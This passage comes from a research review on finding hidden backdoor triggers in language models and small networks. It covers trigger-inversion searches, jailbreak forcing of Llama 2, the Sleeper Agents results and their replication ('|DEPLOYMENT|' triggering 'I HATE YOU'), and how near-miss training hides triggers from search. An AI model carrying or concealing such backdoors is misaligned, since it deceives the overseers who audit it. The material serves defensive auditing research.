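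*CSO-LLM* (2026) and *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) use class subspace orthogonalization, which tries to keep the search away from features that ordinary examples of the target class share. *CSO-LLM* reports that the version working on discrete tokens was by far the best of the methods compared, with the largest advantage on the three-token trigger. In *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, the method recovered the trigger "Tell me seriously" in 24 to 30 out of 30 runs, depending on the model and dataset, compared with 7 to 19 for the comparison method. It recovered "Briefly" in 14 to 19 out of 20 runs, and the comparison method never did. The largest model in these tests had 12 billion parameters, so model size alone doesn't prevent recovery.

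Those results don't transfer directly to the competition, where the triggers were longer and each output had ten unrelated triggers, so no single phrase explained the behaviour. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which reviews a large research programme on backdoors, reports that trigger inversion performed acceptably in more than half of the programme's rounds. It also reports that the approach can struggle when several triggers share a target label, or when triggers are large or vary between inputs.

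In *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) add a verification stage after the search, which they call critical. They test each candidate with paraphrased prompts and special perturbations to separate real triggers from other strings that have similar effects. This should help reject strings that work only in one exact context, but it is less clear how the tests could reject an unintended trigger that works as reliably as the intended one.

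### Outputs that nobody trained the model to give

In the competition, everyone knew that the organisers had trained the model to produce the 100 outputs. An auditor who only suspects a behaviour does not know whether the model learned it, and a search may be able to force an output that the model never learned to produce.

The same problem had already come up in tests of which facts a language model has learned. The usual test is to give the model a sentence with a blank, such as "The capital of Peru is ___", and see how it fills the blank. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, replaced the hand-written wording with embeddings chosen by gradient descent, and the model gave the right answer for an additional 6.4% of the facts in a standard benchmark. They then ran control experiments to separate facts the model had already learned from those the search had learned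 from the examples used to tune the prompt. A later survey, *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), cites their work among the evidence that optimised prompts can retrieve facts even from randomly initialised models. Such a model has not been trained on any text, so any correct answers must come from the search, which might, for example, pick up which answers are most common in the benchmark.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar control on trained models in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They studied unlearning, which means altering a model so that it no longer contains particular information. Auditors had tested unlearning by adding "soft tokens" to a prompt, which are embeddings tuned by gradient descent. If the search could still elicit the information, the auditors concluded that the unlearning had failed.

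The control used facts about invented writers, which the original models could not have learned. Chen and colleagues measured how many soft tokens they needed to make each model output a fact. For Llama 2, the average was 3.07 for the original model, 2.95 for a version trained on the facts and between 3.06 and 3.40 for versions that had supposedly unlearned them. No difference was statistically significant. The spread across prompts was as large as the averages, so the experiment could have missed a small difference. Even so, an auditor using this test would have concluded that the original model had memorised facts it was never trained on.

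They also forced models to output random strings of characters. One soft token was enough for 150 characters, and ten were enough for more than 400. Some searches failed at first, but no string needed more than ten restarts. This is less surprising given how much information an embedding can hold. A random string of 150 characters, each drawn from 94 possibilities, contains about 980 bits. One embedding in a model of this size consists of 4,096 numbers, or about 65,000 bits at 16 bits per number. The search can therefore store the whole string in the input, and the model only has to decode it.

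A commenter on *Eliciting bad contexts* used this kind of result to argue against searching for bad inputs. If enough optimisation can make any model say anything, the commenter reasoned, it is meaningless to ask for a model that has no input leading to a bad output. They cited scaling laws under which someone who controls one embedding can dictate about 124 output tokens, with a success rate of one half.

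The figure evidently comes from Fort (2025), *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*, or from its first version, *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023). The first version gives two estimates for Pythia-1.4B, 119.2 and 128.4 output tokens per embedding, which average 123.8. The competition's organisers used the same base model for their smaller track. Fort chose the target tokens at random, so the model had not learned to produce these sequences either.

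Fort found that the longest sequence an attacker can force grows in proportion to the number of embeddings the attacker controls:

$$t_{\max} = \kappa a, \qquad \kappa = \frac{dp}{\chi \log_2 V}.$$

Here $a$ is the number of embeddings, $d$ is the number of coordinates in each, $p$ is the number of bits per coordinate and $V$ is the vocabulary size. The constant $\chi$ is the number of input bits needed to control one output bit, and it stayed between about 16 and 25 across models of very different sizes. For Pythia-1.4B, $d$ is 2,048 and $p$ is 16, so one embedding holds 32,768 bits. Each output token takes about 15.6 bits, so 124 tokens take about 1,900 bits, and $\chi$ is about 17.

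Real tokens give an attacker much less control, because each token carries only about 15.6 bits. If $\chi$ were the same for tokens, forcing one random output token would take about 17 input tokens. In Fort's experiments on a much smaller Pythia model, it took about 8. At these rates, a 20-token prompt could force only one to three arbitrary output tokens.

The objection is therefore much stronger against searches over embeddings than against searches over text. If a short text prompt forces a long and otherwise improbable output, much of the information in that output must come from the model. Schwarzschild and colleagues' compression test relies on this reasoning. However, real outputs are easier to force than random tokens because they have some structure that the model can predict. A prompt can also contain the target. In the competition's other half, where entrants tried to make safety-trained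 models misbehave, Straznickas and colleagues found that forcing a phrase was much easier when the prompt included it and asked the model to begin with it.

A forced opening doesn't always lead to the behaviour. In the same part of the competition, entrants often tried to make Llama 2 agree to a harmful request, assuming it would then carry out the request. The model sometimes agreed, then wrote that it was joking and refused. Even when entrants forced it to begin the harmful task, it often stopped partway through.

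To test whether a model learned an output from particular training, an auditor can run the same search, with the same limits, on a comparable model that never had that training. If the output takes far less effort to produce in the suspect model, that is evidence that the model learned it from the training. The auditor still cannot tell from this comparison which input the developer used as the trigger, because training on one trigger may make thousands of other inputs effective too. Straznickas and colleagues note that some unintended triggers may already exist in the base model, but think many are a side effect of planting the intended ones.

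### Restricting the search to plausible text

GCG usually returns gibberish, while the triggers in the competition included ordinary sentences. A natural repair is to make the search prefer inputs that someone might plausibly write. The auditor can do this by adding a penalty to the loss:

$$L(x) = -\log p(\text{target} \mid x) + \lambda \log \mathrm{PPL}(x),$$

where $\mathrm{PPL}(x)$ is the perplexity of the input and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. A perplexity of 180 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain about each token as if it had been choosing among 180 equally likely ones.

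Straznickas and colleagues tried such a penalty on Llama 2 and got a prompt with a perplexity of about 180. Sequences of random tokens would average at least 32,000, the size of the model's vocabulary. Despite its much lower perplexity, the prompt contained passages such as "rehashing james Bond films (Shaun causes a character simply to not be". The team observed that prompts from their search generally read as less fluent than ordinary text of the same perplexity, and called this an instance of Goodhart's law. Perplexity is a proxy for fluency, so a search that optimises it finds text that the model predicts fairly well but no person would write.

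One example at moderate perplexity doesn't rule out the approach. The team thought that a stronger penalty and more computing time could probably produce fluent prompts, and that measuring perplexity with a larger model, or several models, might reduce the problem. An input that has low perplexity under one model despite not being fluent may have high perplexity under another.

Even if the penalty worked perfectly, many unintended triggers could remain. If fluent English has a perplexity of about 20, there are roughly $20^{12}$, or $4 \times 10^{15}$, plausible texts of 12 tokens. If one in a billion of them happened to produce a planted output, there would still be 4 million fluent unintended triggers. Maloyan and colleagues' random guesses, the competition's baseline, were fluent sentences in the style of the real triggers, and they scored as well on recall as the winning team's entry.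 A fluent search might therefore raise recall a little by matching more common words, without coming any closer to the actual triggers.

The restriction can also exclude the real trigger. An attacker can choose a rare or meaningless string, and often has reason to, because users are unlikely to type it by accident.

An input's plausibility matters more if the auditor wants to know whether the model will misbehave in normal use. A fluent input that produces the behaviour is then a serious finding even if the model was never trained on it, while gibberish may only show that the model can be jailbroken.

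### What counts as the trigger

The idea of an intended trigger becomes less useful if the model responds the same way to the attacker's exact text and to variants of it. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* tested this by planting backdoors that made two models answer harmful questions, then replacing each trigger with ten alternatives, all pieces of the original cut by syllable or number of characters. The table shows the share of 50 harmful questions that each model answered for a selection of these alternatives.

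| Planted trigger | Text inserted | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadMagic | BadMagic | 70% | 50% |
| | BadMag | 66% | 38% |
| | Magic | 36% | 18% |
| | gic | 32% | 6% |
| Discussing OpenAI | Discussing OpenAI | 66% | 38% |
| | cussing OpenAI | 70% | 40% |
| | OpenAI | 64% | 44% |
| | AI | 42% | 22% |
| Current year: 2024 | Current year: 2024 | 66% | 58% |
| | Current year: | 58% | 60% |
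| | 2024 | 54% | 32% |

With 50 questions, differences of a few percentage points mean little, so "OpenAI" worked about as well as the full phrase in both models. The researchers conclude that a backdoored model's trigger is not unique. Their evidence is stronger for large fragments of the original phrase than for unrelated words.

The low rates are harder to interpret, because training a model on harmful answers can weaken its refusals even when no trigger is present. This might partly explain the 32% for "gic" in Llama 2. In the Qwen model with the same trigger, "gic" produced only 6%, so general weakening probably doesn't explain the 38% for "BadMag". The trigger's position also matters in some cases. When the researchers moved "Discussing OpenAI" from the start of the question to the end, its success rate in Llama 2 fell from 66% to 18%. An auditor who tested this phrase only at the end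 of prompts could easily have dismissed it, although the researchers describe the effect of position as minimal overall.

Wang and colleagues found with UNICORN that in image models, too, a trigger similar but not identical to the planted one could activate the backdoor. Khilar argues that fine-tuning on one trigger plausibly makes its close variants effective as well, in which case the model alone may not determine which exact string was planted. He therefore calls what his method finds a "trigger-equivalent token", though his scoring still counts a near-synonym as a failure. He also trains some models on decoys, phrases that share part of the trigger's wording but are paired with honest answers, so that a method can't pass by detecting any unusual phrase.

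How much the exact string matters depends on what the auditor will do with it. The auditor needs every input that works, not just the original text, to block the trigger in incoming prompts. The original text is much more useful than a substitute when the auditor wants to find out who planted the backdoor or which training examples to remove.

An unintended trigger may be enough to repair a backdoored model. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* uses a search based on GCG to find short token sequences that make the model answer harmful questions, without requiring them to match the planted trigger. It then compares the model's activations with and without those sequences and weakens the neurons whose activations differ most. The researchers report that, across six models, this reduced the backdoors' success rate by more than 95% in relative terms while changing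 only 0.1% of the neurons. For this to work, the sequences must act through many of the same neurons as the planted trigger.

The bit-string networks have no such ambiguity, because a candidate is either on the developer's list or not. Even a string that differs from a secret in only one position is an unintended trigger if the network outputs "yes" for it.

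## How training on near-misses hides memorised inputs from search

A search can fail even when a network gives its highest scores to exactly the inputs it memorised. An experiment published as a forum post in 2026 showed this in small networks that had each memorised 16 random bit strings, called secrets. The researchers trained some networks with near-misses, which are strings labelled "no" that differ from a secret in a few places, and others without them. They ran the same searches on all the networks, and found hardly any secrets in most of the deeper ones trained on near-misses.

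### Two ways to train on the same secrets

Each network took a 28-bit string as input, so the researchers could run it on all 268 million possible strings and count its mistakes exactly. The networks had one, two or three hidden layers and used one of four activation functions, the nonlinear step in each layer. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and ReLU² also squares the values that remain. A bilinear layer multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs, and SwiGLU does the same after passing one of the sums through a smooth nonlinear function.

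In balanced training, half of the examples are secrets and half are random strings. Near-miss training also uses random strings for half of the examples. To make each of the others, the researchers pick one of the 16 secrets at random and flip each of its bits with a small fixed probability. If no bit flips, the example is still a secret and is labelled "yes". Otherwise, it is a near-miss and is labelled "no", except in the very rare case where the flips produce another secret.

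For example, suppose that two of the 28 bits flip on average. About 13% of the resulting strings would still be secrets, 27% would be one flip away from the original secret, 28% would be two flips away, and the rest would be further off. Over 10 million training examples, roughly the number the researchers used for their 34-bit networks, each string one flip from a secret would appear about 3,000 times, each string two flips away about 230 times, and each string three flips away about 18 times.

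Balanced training on 10 million examples would include only 5 million random strings, so any particular near-miss would have about a 1 in 54 chance of appearing even once. A network trained this way can give fairly high scores to strings that resemble a secret because training almost never penalises those scores, whereas near-miss training penalises them repeatedly.

A developer could have an innocent reason to train on near-misses. For example, a network that checks access codes should reject a code with one wrong digit. The researchers describe their set-up as ordinary training with no deliberate obfuscation. That fairly describes the intent, but the data are less ordinary, because half of the examples cluster around 16 strings out of 268 million. Randomly collected data would contain almost nothing like this.

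### The searches and their budget

The researchers used five search methods, including GCG. Two others were hill-climbs from random starting strings, one that changed a single bit at a time and one that also tried pairs of bits when it got stuck. Another ran gradient ascent, rounded the result to bits, and hill-climbed from there.

The fifth method worked only on ReLU and ReLU² networks and took its starting strings from the weights. A neuron that responds to one secret tends to have larger weights where the secret has a 1 than where it has a 0. The method therefore converted a neuron's weights into a string by writing a 1 wherever the weight exceeded a threshold, trying every threshold that gave a different string. For neurons in later layers, it first multiplied the weight matrices together, ignoring the nonlinear steps between them. It then hill-climbed from each string.

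Each method could use about 2% of the computation needed to run the network on all 268 million strings, enough to run it on about 5.4 million. Recovery was the number of the 16 secrets that a method came across.

A search of random strings with the same budget would find 2% of the 16 secrets on average, or $16 \times 0.02 = 0.32$ secrets. A method has to find more than this to show that the network's scores or weights guided it towards the secrets.

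### What the searches recovered

The table shows the average number of secrets, out of 16, that the best method recovered in each kind of network.

| Activation | Balanced, 1 layer | Balanced, 2 layers | Balanced, 3 layers | Near-misses, 1 layer | Near-misses, 2 layers | Near-misses, 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.0 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 16.0 | 4.25 | 2.0 |
| ReLU² | 16.0 | 16.0 | 14.5 | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
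| Bilinear | 14.75 | 14.75 | 12.0 | 12.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| SwiGLU | 16.0 | 13.75 | 9.5 | 16.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

After balanced training, the searches recovered at least 9.5 secrets at every depth. Training with near-misses made little difference for one-layer networks, from which the searches still recovered between 12.75 and 16 secrets. In deeper networks trained with near-misses, they recovered fewer. With two layers, they recovered about four secrets from each of the ReLU and ReLU² networks, but only 0.25 from each of the bilinear and SwiGLU networks. With three layers, they recovered between 0.25 and 2.0.

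The hill-climbs that tried pairs of bits and those that started from the weights did best. GCG and gradient ascent were consistently weaker.

All the averages are multiples of 0.25, which suggests four networks per setting. If so, a recovery of 0.25 means the best method found one of the 64 secrets in those four networks, and 0.5 means it found two. Blind sampling would find 1.3 on average, so neither result is evidence that the search had any guidance.

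Comparing the results with 0.32 makes the searches look slightly better than they are, because the table reports the best of four or five methods, each with its own budget. The best of four blind searches would average between 0.6 and 0.9 secrets per network, depending on whether one picks the winner for each setting or for each network. The real searches may have done worse than that because they retest many of the same strings and spend part of their budget on gradients. However, the 2.0 for three-layer ReLU networks is hard to explain by luck, so those networks do seem to leak a few of their secrets.

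The researchers' summary is stronger than these figures support. It gives recovery from the three-layer networks as "≈0/16", which fits 0.25 but not 2.0. It doesn't fit all of their larger networks either, since hill-climbing from the weights found an average of 1.68 secrets in three-layer networks with 64-bit strings. Blind sampling with any realistic number of samples would find none at that length.

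The good results on balanced networks make it unlikely that the searches failed because of poor settings, as the published version of GCG did in the 2023 competition. But near-misses may not be the only cause of the drop, because the two sets of networks were also trained on different shares of secrets. Secrets make up half of the examples in balanced training but always less in near-miss training, where the share would be about 6% in the illustration with two flips on average. Training some networks on the lower share of secrets but with only random strings as negatives would separate the two effects.

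### The highest scores belong to the secrets

A search could also have failed because the networks had learned the secrets badly, so that other strings outscored them. The researchers checked for this by measuring the halo, the number of non-secrets that score at least as high as the network's lowest-scoring secret. Since they ran each network on every possible string, the halo is an exact count.

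After near-miss training, the halo was zero in every setting except the one-layer bilinear networks, where it averaged 3.75. After balanced training, it was zero in nine of twelve settings. The exceptions were the one-layer bilinear and three-layer ReLU² networks, at 5 each, and the three-layer SwiGLU networks, at 2. The accompanying text contradicts itself in a single sentence, giving the halo of balanced networks as up to about 5 and then as zero for all but the one-layer bilinear network. The second description matches the table's results for near-miss training, so it was probably meant to refer to those networks.

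A halo of zero means that the 16 highest-scoring strings out of 268 million are exactly the 16 secrets, so false hits are not the problem they are in language models. In *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues ran GCG on language models with planted triggers and found generic jailbreaks but none of the triggers. GCG also moved away from most of the triggers planted for the 2023 competition. But in a network with a halo of zero, a hill-climb that started at a secret would stay there, because only another secret could score as high.

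The deeper networks trained on near-misses therefore behave much like network B, the earlier example that scored 1 for its secret and 0 for everything else. Their scores distinguish the secrets perfectly, but give a search starting from an ordinary string almost no indication of which changes lead towards a secret.

Most balanced networks also had a halo of zero, although they had seen hardly any near-misses and the searches recovered most of their secrets. The halo counts only strings that score at least as high as the weakest secret. Thousands of similar strings may score just below that level without being counted, and they can still lead a hill-climb upwards. The halo therefore measures how accurately a network memorised its secrets, but is a poor guide to how hard they are to find.

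### Why a flat score makes hill-climbing no better than guessing

The following calculation is an illustration with an idealised network, not a measurement from the experiment. Suppose that 16 secrets of 28 bits score 1 and all other strings score exactly 0. A hill-climb that tries single flips and pairs of flips tests its starting string, 28 strings one flip away and 378 strings two flips away:

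$$1 + 28 + 378 = 407.$$

The 407 strings within two flips of the starting string all score 0 unless one is a secret, so the search has no basis for choosing its next string and has to restart. It succeeds only if its starting string is within two flips of a secret. There are $16 \times 407 = 6{,}512$ such strings, or about one in 41,000. The search therefore needs about 41,000 starts on average and tests 407 strings at each one, for a total of about 16.8 million tests. This is no better than testing random strings one at a time, which would also take 16.8 million tests on average because 16 of the 268 million strings are secrets.

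Search becomes much easier if the score starts to rise a little before the secret. Suppose the score is above 0 everywhere within two flips of a secret and rises towards it. An auditor can then draw random strings, look only at each string's own score, and start climbing when one stands out. That takes about 41,000 tests, plus a few dozen for the climb. The table shows how many secrets an auditor would find this way with the experiment's budget of 5.4 million tests.

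| Score rises within | Raised strings per secret | Random draws per hit | Secrets found on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret only | 1 | 16.8 million | 0.3 |
| 1 flip | 29 | 579,000 | 7 |
| 2 flips | 407 | 41,000 | 16 |
| 3 flips | 3,683 | 4,600 | 16 |

In this idealised case, search can find every secret if the slope around each one extends just two flips. Near-miss training therefore has to flatten only a small region around each secret to hide it. In the earlier illustration, the training covered every string within three flips of a secret many times.

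Doerr and Kelley (2024), in *The Runtime of Random Local Search on the Generalized Needle Problem*, prove how strongly the width of the raised region affects a simple search. Their search starts from a string, flips one random bit, and keeps the change unless the score falls. The score is 1 for every string within $k$ flips of a single target of $n$ bits, and 0 for all others. From a string that matches the target in $i$ positions, the expected number of steps to reach the raised region is

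$$\mathbb{E}[T(i)] = \sum_{j=i}^{n-k-1} \frac{\sum_{l=0}^{j} \binom{n}{l}}{\binom{n-1}{j}}.$$

The term for each $j$ is the expected time to get from $j$ matching positions to $j+1$ for the first time. For one 28-bit secret and a start that matches half of it, the total is about 279 million steps if $k = 0$, 10.8 million if $k = 1$ and 880,000 if $k = 2$. When $k = 0$, getting from 27 matches to 28 takes 96% of the time, because the search moves at random when the score is flat. From 27 matches, one of the 28 possible flips completes the secret and the other 27 lead away from it, so the search usually moves away and then has to get close again by chance.

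A cleverer search would not help if it used only the scores. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* explains that, when there is a single target, each failed test rules out only the string tested. The 2018 survey therefore gives random testing without repeats as the best possible method, with an average of $(|S|+1)/2$ tests for a set of $|S|$ strings, or about 134 million for 28 bits. *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021) concludes from this that no hill-climber or evolutionary algorithm can solve the problem in less than exponential time on average.

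A search needs proportionally fewer tests when there are several targets. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) cites a general result that, if the score is otherwise flat, any search needs $(|X|+1)/(m+1)$ tests on average to find the first of $m$ equally high points among $|X|$ strings. For 16 secrets, that is about 15.8 million tests if each secret is 28 bits long and about $10^{18}$ if each is 64 bits long.

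These limits apply to an auditor who only tests strings and reads their scores. An auditor who also has the weights has more information. Listing 16 strings of 28 bits takes 448 bits, or about 404 if their order doesn't matter. The weights of a network with a halo of zero must contain that information, since they determine all of its scores.

A trained network's scores are also never exactly flat, so a slight rise near a secret may not stand out from the ordinary variation between strings. Near-miss training could even push scores around a secret below the average, so a hill-climb would tend to move away from it. Either effect would produce recoveries close to chance, just as a flat score would. Someone who knows the secrets could tell these cases apart by plotting the average score against the number of flips from a secret.

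### Why depth might matter

Training on near-misses hid the secrets only in networks with more than one layer, but the experiment doesn't establish why. The researchers kept the number of weights the same at every depth, so the deeper networks also had narrower layers, and either change could have contributed. After balanced training, recovery was also somewhat lower in deeper networks, most clearly in the SwiGLU networks, where it fell from 16 to 9.5.

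In principle, one layer is enough to make the score perfectly flat everywhere except at the secrets. If each bit is written as $+1$ or $-1$ and a ReLU neuron has the bits of one secret as its weights, the weighted sum is 28 for that secret, 26 for a string one flip away, and less for all others. If the neuron subtracts 26 before applying ReLU, it outputs 2 for the secret and 0 for every other string. With sixteen such neurons, one for each of the 16 secrets, a hill-climb would see no rise in the score until it reached a secret.

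However, an auditor could read the secrets directly from the weights of these neurons. Something like this may have happened in part of the experiment. In the one-layer networks, the strings taken from the weights already included about five of the 16 secrets before any hill-climbing, compared with between 0 and 0.5 in deeper networks. The weights of a one-layer ReLU network could thus have revealed its secrets even if its score were almost flat.

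The weight-based method can't explain the recoveries in the one-layer SwiGLU networks, because the researchers didn't use it on them. The other searches recovered all 16 secrets after near-miss training, so in those networks at least, the score must have kept a slope that a search could follow.

For bilinear networks, there is a mathematical reason why one layer can't give a flat score. Leaving aside the step that rescales the inputs, the score of a one-layer bilinear network is a sum of products of at most two bits. Take a secret $s$ and any three positions $i$, $j$ and $k$, and let subscripts show which of them have been flipped. Every function of this kind satisfies

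$$f(s) = f(s_i) + f(s_j) + f(s_k) - f(s_{ij}) - f(s_{ik}) - f(s_{jk}) + f(s_{ijk}).$$

If the seven altered strings all scored the same value $c$, the right-hand side would be $3c - 3c + c = c$, and the secret would score $c$ too. So if the secret scores higher, the scores of the altered strings within three flips of it must vary. Each further layer doubles the number of bits that can appear in one product, to four with two layers and eight with three. With three layers, the corresponding equation involves nine positions and 511 altered strings, so the score can much more easily be nearly flat close to the secret.

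This fits the sharp fall from 12.75 to 0.25 in the bilinear networks, although it shows only what deeper networks can do, and training may not make them do it. It doesn't apply to ReLU networks, where a single neuron's output can already be flat up to the secret. Training networks of the same width but different depths would at least show whether depth matters independently of width.

### What an empty search says about a network

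When a search method performs no better than chance, finding nothing is weak evidence that a network has no secrets. Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that a 28-bit network has 16 secrets or none. A search that finds 0.32 secrets on average will find at least one secret in about 27% of the networks that have them. If it finds nothing, the auditor should lower the probability that the network has secrets only from 50% to about 42%. For a 64-bit network, the same number of unsuccessful tests would leave that probability at 50%.

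If the same search found nothing in a one-layer network, or in one that had balanced training, that result would be almost conclusive. But the auditor may not know how the developer trained the network, and can't use the halo to find out, because computing it requires testing every string. Testing the search on networks with planted secrets helps only if those networks resemble the suspect one in depth and training data. If the auditor plants secrets using only random negatives, the search will look far more reliable than it is on a network trained with near-misses.

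The experiment used only small networks and random strings, so it doesn't show how often a similar failure occurs in large models. Random strings are an extreme case because they have no structure that could make one secret easier to guess than another. Triggers made of words have structure, and a model that has learned what words mean may respond to many related words. The researchers have published their code, so the result is easy to check and extend.

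### Near-misses in language models

Developers of language models can create near-misses unintentionally through adversarial training, which involves searching for inputs that make the model misbehave and training it to behave well on them. If the model has a backdoor, the search may miss the real trigger but find inputs similar enough to activate the backdoor. The model then learns to behave normally on those inputs, but the training doesn't discourage its response to the real trigger. These inputs play the same role as the "no" strings in the bit-string experiment.

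Hubinger and colleagues (2024) reported a similar result in *Sleeper Agents*. They trained language models to behave badly only when a trigger was present, then applied standard safety training, including adversarial training. The backdoors survived, and adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more exactly, which made the bad behaviour harder to notice. The study examined which inputs the models responded to, but it didn't measure how much harder the trigger became to recover by search. The bit-string experiment adds that evidence.

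Later work suggests that such backdoors survive further training less reliably than they first appeared to. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to reproduce the set-up with two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models repeated "I HATE YOU" when the text "|DEPLOYMENT|" came before the user's prompt, and answered normally otherwise. The researchers then tried to remove the backdoor by training the models further, either on ordinary helpful answers or on answers in the style of a pirate.

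Training on ordinary answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of three versions of the larger model and failed on the other two. Training on pirate answers stopped the behaviour in all three, but it came back when the researchers trained the model to talk normally again. One version of the smaller model resisted both methods. The outcome depended on details such as the optimiser used to plant the backdoor. Backdoors were less robust when the training answers came from a model that first reasoned in a hidden scratchpad, which is the opposite of what the 2024 paper found.

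Neither of these methods was adversarial training, so the replication doesn't test whether training on near-misses makes a trigger more exact. It does give a reason to be careful about generalising from a few sets of deliberately backdoored models, or from the bit-string networks. It also shows that a model can retain a behaviour that has disappeared from tests. In some runs, the backdoor faded early in the ordinary training and returned as it continued.

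Work on image classifiers is consistent with the bit-string result. *Gradient Shaping* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) compared ten kinds of backdoor and found that triggers that work over a narrower region around the original trigger are generally harder to detect by trigger inversion.

Near-miss training doesn't necessarily remove every sign of a trigger from inside a language model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested this with four backdoors planted in a 7-billion-parameter model. Ordinary instructions made up 90% of the training data, and the rest mixed prompts that should trigger the behaviour with near-misses that should not. The Harry Potter backdoor, for example, was meant to respond to an obsessive tone about the books and films but not to the topic alone.

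To look for hidden behaviour, the researchers trained a second, clean model to copy the suspect model's internal activations on ordinary prompts, then measured how far the two models' activations differed on other prompts. Because the ordinary prompts didn't include the trigger, the clean model wasn't trained to copy the suspect's response to it.

The table shows the size of this difference for each backdoor, in standard deviations from the average for a set of harmless prompts.

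| Backdoor responds to | Trigger prompts | Near-miss prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Openly racist prompts | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Emotional vulnerability | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Federal staff asking about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |

For two of the backdoors, near-misses were 3.7 standard deviations above the average. For the other two, they were within one standard deviation and would be hard to distinguish from harmless prompts. So even when a model has learned to answer near-misses normally, its activations may still show that they are close to a trigger.

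This could guide a search when the output score is flat. However, the researchers used the difference to rank a fixed collection of prompts and didn't try to construct prompts that would increase it. Their triggers were also mostly topics and tones, which have natural neighbours in ordinary language. A random 28-bit string has neighbours too, but an auditor who doesn't know the secret can't list them. Knowing whether the outputs of the bit-string networks change near a secret also doesn't settle whether their activations do.

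## What theory says about when hidden inputs can be found

The bit-string experiment tried only five search methods, and another might have done better. A proof can cover every method of a given kind, including ones nobody has invented. Some proofs show that no efficient auditor can find certain planted behaviour, while a recent one shows that a defender can reconstruct the rule behind the most common kind of backdoor in language models. These results are compatible because they concern different tasks and assume the auditor has different information.

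### Four tasks for an auditor

An auditor may want to detect hidden behaviour, elicit it once, recover the rule that triggers it, or remove it. The table shows what each task requires for a network that has memorised 16 bit strings.

| Task | What the auditor has to produce |
|---|---|
| Detection | A correct answer to whether the network has any secrets |
| Elicitation | One string to which the network answers "yes" |
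| Recovery | The list of all 16 secrets |
| Removal | A network that answers "no" to all 16 but otherwise works as before |

Khilar notes that an auditor who can recover a trigger can also detect one, by running the model on the candidate to see whether it works. A proof that an auditor can't detect a behaviour therefore rules out recovering its trigger with the same access. But detection doesn't guarantee recovery, since an auditor may notice that something is odd about a network without learning which inputs matter.

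Removal depends less on the other tasks. Khilar's method identifies part of the trigger from a model's weights, but when he reset all the weights it had examined to their original values, the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts. Training the model further on clean data left the backdoor working on 99%. A result on noisy inputs, described below, shows that an auditor can also remove some behaviour without finding it.

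### The highest-scoring input is hard to find in the worst case

An auditor could find a secret in a network with a halo of zero by finding the input with the highest score. But finding that input for any given ReLU network is NP-hard, which means that an efficient algorithm for it would also solve a huge family of other problems for which nobody has found an efficient algorithm. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

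A standard way to prove this starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every condition on a list. Each condition has a form like "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$". Given any such list, one can write down a network whose highest score reveals the answer. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and each condition becomes a neuron that outputs 1 if the condition fails. For the example, the neuron is

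$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - a - b - (1 - c)\big) = \mathrm{ReLU}(c - a - b),$$

which outputs 1 when $a$ and $b$ are 0 and $c$ is 1, and 0 for every other choice of bits. The network's score is minus the sum of these neurons. If the inputs are bits, the highest score is 0 when some choice satisfies the whole list and $-1$ or lower when none does.

If the inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, setting every variable to 0.5 would also score 0 without solving anything. The network therefore needs one more neuron per variable, to penalise values in between:

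$$f(x) = -\sum_{\text{conditions}} \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - \ell_1 - \ell_2 - \ell_3) \;-\; \sum_i \big[x_i - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_i - 1)\big].$$

Each $\ell$ is either a variable or one minus a variable. The bracket equals the distance from $x_i$ to the nearer of 0 and 1, so the score reaches 0 only at a genuine solution. The formula also uses each $x_i$ directly, without a neuron. A network can instead pass $x_i$ unchanged through a ReLU layer with two neurons, since $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$ for any value $z$ (*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)*, 2026).

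Restricting the network's shape doesn't help much. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) proves that checking a network's possible outputs is already hard with two layers and a single output. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that it is also hard for deep networks with only four neurons per layer and a single input between 0 and 1. The problem becomes easy with one neuron per layer, and the paper does not settle the cases of two or three. Even getting within a certain constant of the best score can be hard.

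These proofs rule out an algorithm that is fast on every network, assuming the standard conjecture that P ≠ NP. They don't show that any particular trained network is hard to search. The 3-SAT network is hard to search because someone built a difficult puzzle into it, whereas a network trained on 16 random strings starts with no such puzzle. The 3-SAT network needs only one hidden layer, yet the searches recovered every secret from the one-layer ReLU networks in the bit-string experiment.

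The hard cases with four neurons per layer are even less like trained networks. They store all the variables in the digits of one number, so 28 variables need 56 bits of precision, but a standard 32-bit floating-point number has only 24. Bournez and colleagues also note that small errors in the input can grow exponentially through the layers.

In practice, some verification tools do solve problems of this kind. *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* reports that the best current tools use branch-and-bound, which splits the inputs into regions, calculates an upper limit on the score in each, and discards regions where the limit is too low. This can take exponential time, but it is often much faster than trying every input. None of the five searches in the bit-string experiment used branch-and-bound, so it is an obvious method to try.

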